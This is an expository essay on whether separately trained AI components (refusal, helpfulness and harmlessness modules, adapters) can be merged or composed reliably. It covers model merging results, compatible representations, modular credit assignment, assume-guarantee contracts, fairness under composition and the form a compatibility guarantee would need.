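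Choudhary and colleagues had trained the refusal model on 262,000 examples and the labelling model on about 9,000, so they also trained a refusal model on only 9,000. The plain average still got 10.5% of the labels right, and TIES got 0.4%. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but it refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks, about as many as the base model.

The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the failure. The difference in the vectors' lengths may not fully explain it either, but the rerun only reduced that difference and also produced a weaker refusal model. Rescaling the original vectors to the same length before merging would be a cleaner test, which Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work. They tried only equal weights, one small model and one pair of objectives.

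Task vectors nearly at right angles can also merge well. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and another on harder ones. These two specialists' task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10. McClendon also trained a joint model on both sets of tasks with the same method. The versions chosen for testing had trained for five rounds per specialist and nine for the joint model, so the total amount of training was nearly equal.

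On 168 test tasks, two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5%, and the joint model completed 16.1%. These differences could easily be due to chance. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the merged models averaged 0.45 and 0.46 and the joint model averaged 0.54, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. McClendon warns against reading much into this gap because each model was trained only once. Still, it shows that a pass-or-fail score can miss a loss that partial credit detects. The specialists did the same kind of work, so neither had to suppress the other's output, which may be why they merged better than labelling and refusal did.

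Cosine similarity between task vectors is thus a poor substitute for testing the merged model. Counting the parts that survive merging doesn't work either. Choudhary and colleagues' merged models still relied on 49–65% of the attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) that had been needed for labelling, yet they could not produce the labels.

Internal representations are a better guide, and the theoretical limit in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* depends on them. Its formula for the least distortion that merging must cause is

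$$\Delta^2 \cdot \frac{d}{2(d+1)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the specialists' representations and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The formula looks too strong as a limit for every set of specialists. If distortion means squared distance, the midpoint between two specialists has a distortion of $\Delta^2/4$ in any number of dimensions, while the formula approaches $\Delta^2/2$ as $d$ grows. The formula fits the worst arrangement of many specialists, so some sets should be easier to merge than it implies.

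### Training components to fit together

Developers can also train components to work together. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2020) splits image classifiers into an extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into an answer. It calls two networks compatible if the extractor of one works with the head of the other without further training.

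Networks trained independently fail this test even when they have learned the same features. Suppose network A represents its features in the order (wheels, fur) and network B in the order (fur, wheels). A's head outputs "car" when the first number is larger. B's extractor represents a car as (0, 1), so A's head classifies it as an animal.

One way to make two networks compatible is to start both from identical weights. Another is to train both on a shared auxiliary task, which they solve through the same head. If that head uses the first feature to detect wheels, for example, it can work for both networks only if both represent wheels in that feature. Gygli and colleagues tried two such tasks: predicting how far an image had been rotated, and distinguishing the classes that both training sets contained. The training sets were CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs with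 nine classes in common.

| Training | Accuracy after swapping heads |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Identical initial weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation task | 50.1% |
| Shared task on common classes | 65.8% |
| All three measures | 76.7% |
| No swap, for comparison | 85.6% |

Networks trained independently did no better than guessing. The three measures together closed most of the gap without reducing the networks' accuracy on their own tasks.

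The method also works for a component trained later. Gygli and colleagues trained one network, froze the shared heads, and then trained another network to work with them. Accuracy after the swap was still 72.7%. Without such measures, replacement can fail. *Learning Compatible Embeddings* (2021) compared features from old and new face-recognition models and found accuracy near zero unless the new model had been trained for compatibility.

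Adapters for the same language model are more likely to be compatible because they share a pretrained starting point. When Gygli and colleagues started both networks from the same pretrained weights, accuracy after the swap was 74.3% without any auxiliary task. With different pretrained weights, accuracy was only 19.7%, even with the shared rotation task. Components built on different base models would probably be much harder to combine.

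But both image classifiers were trained for the same kind of task, naming the object in a picture. A helpfulness component and a harmlessness component could process each other's signals perfectly and still favor opposite replies. A shared auxiliary task, such as predicting how dangerous a prompt is, might help them represent the prompt similarly, but it wouldn't determine which component should prevail.

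### Changing one component without disturbing the others

Replaceable components also need a learning method that can correct one without changing the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a kitchen where one cook heats tortillas, another adds meat and a third wraps the burritos. If the meat makes customers ill, their complaints should change only what the meat cook does.

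Their condition is that the feedback signals for different decisions must be independent, given what happened and the current state of every component:

$$I(\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_T \mid x, f) = 0$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the feedback signal for decision $t$, $x$ is the record of what happened and $f$ stands for the current components. $I$ measures how much knowing one signal would shorten a description of the others. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so Chang and colleagues derive a test called the modularity criterion. A developer can apply it before any training by drawing a graph of the learning algorithm's calculations and checking whether any hidden quantity feeds into more than one signal.

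Policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, always fail the test. Suppose three actions are equally likely and the one chosen earns a reward of 1. The signal for that action's score is +0.67, and the signal for each of the other two is −0.33, because the probabilities must sum to one. Q-learning and Sarsa update only the value of the action just taken, so they pass as long as no state repeats within a run. The components must also have separate parameters to be fully independent.

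Chang and colleagues used small tasks that required three decisions and changed one of the decisions after training. A modular method that met these conditions adapted up to 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, although both had learned the original task at similar speeds. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action did better than ordinary PPO but worse than the modular method, so separate networks don't explain the whole advantage.

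Passing this test doesn't make components compatible. Components trained in separate runs pass easily because they share no feedback, but Choudhary and colleagues' two models still merged badly. Compatibility may even require some dependence. Gygli and colleagues achieved compatibility by linking the networks' training, and Q-decomposition is optimal only when every sub-agent learns from the behaviour of the whole system. A frozen shared head is a reasonable compromise because a new component can adapt to it without changing the old ones.

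### Contracts between components

Engineers who assemble systems from separately designed parts have a more formal tool, the assume-guarantee contract. It pairs an assumption about a component's environment with a guarantee about the component's behaviour. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a component fulfils its contract if it delivers the guarantee in every environment that satisfies the assumption. Suppliers can then work separately, and the assembled system will meet its requirement as long as the contracts together imply it.

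Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, apply this to a simplified emergency braking system, using three main contracts:

- Perception: the estimated distance to the car ahead is accurate to within a set error.
- Control: if that distance is too short, the system orders full braking.
- Brakes: full braking reduces speed by a set amount.

Each guarantee supplies something that the next component needs, and a computer-checked proof shows that together they keep the car at a safe distance.

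Tests usually show only that a contract holds with some probability. If one contract holds with probability at least $p_1$ and another with probability at least $p_2$, both hold with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

If one contract holds 99% of the time and another holds 98% of the time, both hold at least 97% of the time. For ten contracts that each hold 99% of the time, this lower bound falls to 90%. The bound applies even if the failures are not independent, but the evidence for each contract must be independent because the confidence levels are multiplied. Two results with 99.9% confidence each give a combined result with 99.8% confidence.

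Vin and colleagues tested the whole braking system in simulation for eight hours and found that it was safe with a probability of at least 91.55%. They then assumed that the sensor makers' guarantees were true, which covered 35% of situations, and used the eight hours to test the rest. This raised the lower bound to 94.59% at the same confidence level. If an engineer later replaces a sensor, only the contracts that involve it need new evidence.

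Alignment components are harder to fit into this scheme. "Harmless" has no definition as exact as a distance in metres, so the evidence would depend on human or model judges. The two probabilities also have to refer to the same situations. A harmlessness component that passes 99% of its tests alone has not been tested on the internal signals it will receive from the other components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if information loses its meaning as it passes between components. This is again the problem of internal fit.

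Circular dependence is another problem. Pacti, the tool that Incer and colleagues built, does not combine two contracts when each component feeds the other and both make assumptions about their inputs. Adapters in a language model feed each other in this way, because each one changes the signals that reach the others in later layers.

Engineering teams handle such loops by agreeing on the quantities they share. *More than the sum of their parts* (2023), an article from the public health research project SIPHER, gives the example of tyre size, which affects a car's handling, performance and vibration. But a layer of a language model passes on thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning that two teams could negotiate over. Components that check finished text avoid the loop because the text travels in only one direction.

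### Fair components, unfair system

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that fair components can form an unfair system. It calls an algorithm fair if people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. For a job advertisement, similar people are those with similar qualifications, and for an advertisement for household goods, they are those about equally likely to buy them.

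Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, but Ana is more likely to buy household goods. A website has room for one advertisement. The employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8, which is fair. A household goods shop bids for Ana with probability 0.75 and for Ben with probability 0.25, which is also fair given their shopping habits. The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both advertisers bid.

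- Ana sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2.
- Ben sees it with probability (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6.

Ben is three times as likely to see the job ad, although the two are equally qualified and neither advertiser acted unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks on which people differ, whatever rule decides between competing bids.

Repeating a single fair decision can also cause unfairness between groups. In one example, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, the average chance of success rises to 93.75% for group B but only 87.5% for group A.

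They also offer a rule that does preserve fairness between the advertisers. The website picks an advertiser at random before looking at the person, then lets only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement. But the space stays empty more often, and Ana's chance of seeing either advertisement falls from 95% to 77.5%.

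A language model could fail in the same way. An honesty component might correct a false belief equally often for two users, while a harmlessness component blocks more replies to one of them because that user mentions drugs. The random rule wouldn't help much, since a reply has to satisfy both objectives. But Dwork and Ilvento's warning still applies that testing components separately can't establish whether a system is fair, because a careful combination of apparently unfair components can also be fair.

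### What a guarantee would have to prove

Let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be the set of components that pass the entry test for objective $i$, and let $F$ be the rule that combines them. For each prompt $x$, let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable replies. A compatibility guarantee would then have this form:

$$\text{if } C_i \in \mathcal{P}_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[F(C_1, \ldots, C_n)(x) \in A(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon \text{ for every } D \in \mathcal{D}$$

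The guarantee is that any components that pass their entry tests will together give an acceptable reply at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time, on every kind of prompt in a stated range $\mathcal{D}$. It has to cover replacements that nobody has built yet, whereas a test of a finished system covers one set of components and one kind of prompt.

On ordinary prompts, $A(x)$ contains the replies that meet a minimum standard on every objective. When no reply can do that, people have to decide which objective may fall below its minimum, because a proof can't determine this. The proofs for adding Q-values and multiplying probabilities don't show that a reply meets every minimum. They concern the best weighted total, which can leave one objective far below its minimum.

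The entry tests also have to exclude some components that work well alone, because no arbitrator can meet every reasonable condition for all possible sub-agents. If the components are frozen, someone also has to show that the combination can produce an acceptable reply.

Both of Choudhary and colleagues' models did well alone, which suggests that an entry test would need to measure how a component performs while others interfere. Suppose that a harmlessness component adds at least 2 points in favour of refusing on every harmful prompt, and a fixed limit keeps the combined effect of all the other components below 1.5 points. The total then favours refusal by more than 0.5 points, whichever other components the developer installs.

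This guarantee holds only for a system that adds up its components' outputs once. A language model passes signals through dozens of layers, and a small change in one layer can grow in later ones. The limit would also restrict what the helpfulness component can do, and the argument assumes that the harmlessness component detects every harmful prompt.

Until someone proves a result like this for real networks, developers have to rely on statistical evidence about the system they tested. If the system handles 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.1% of prompts of that kind. If they install a new honesty component, they have to run the tests again.
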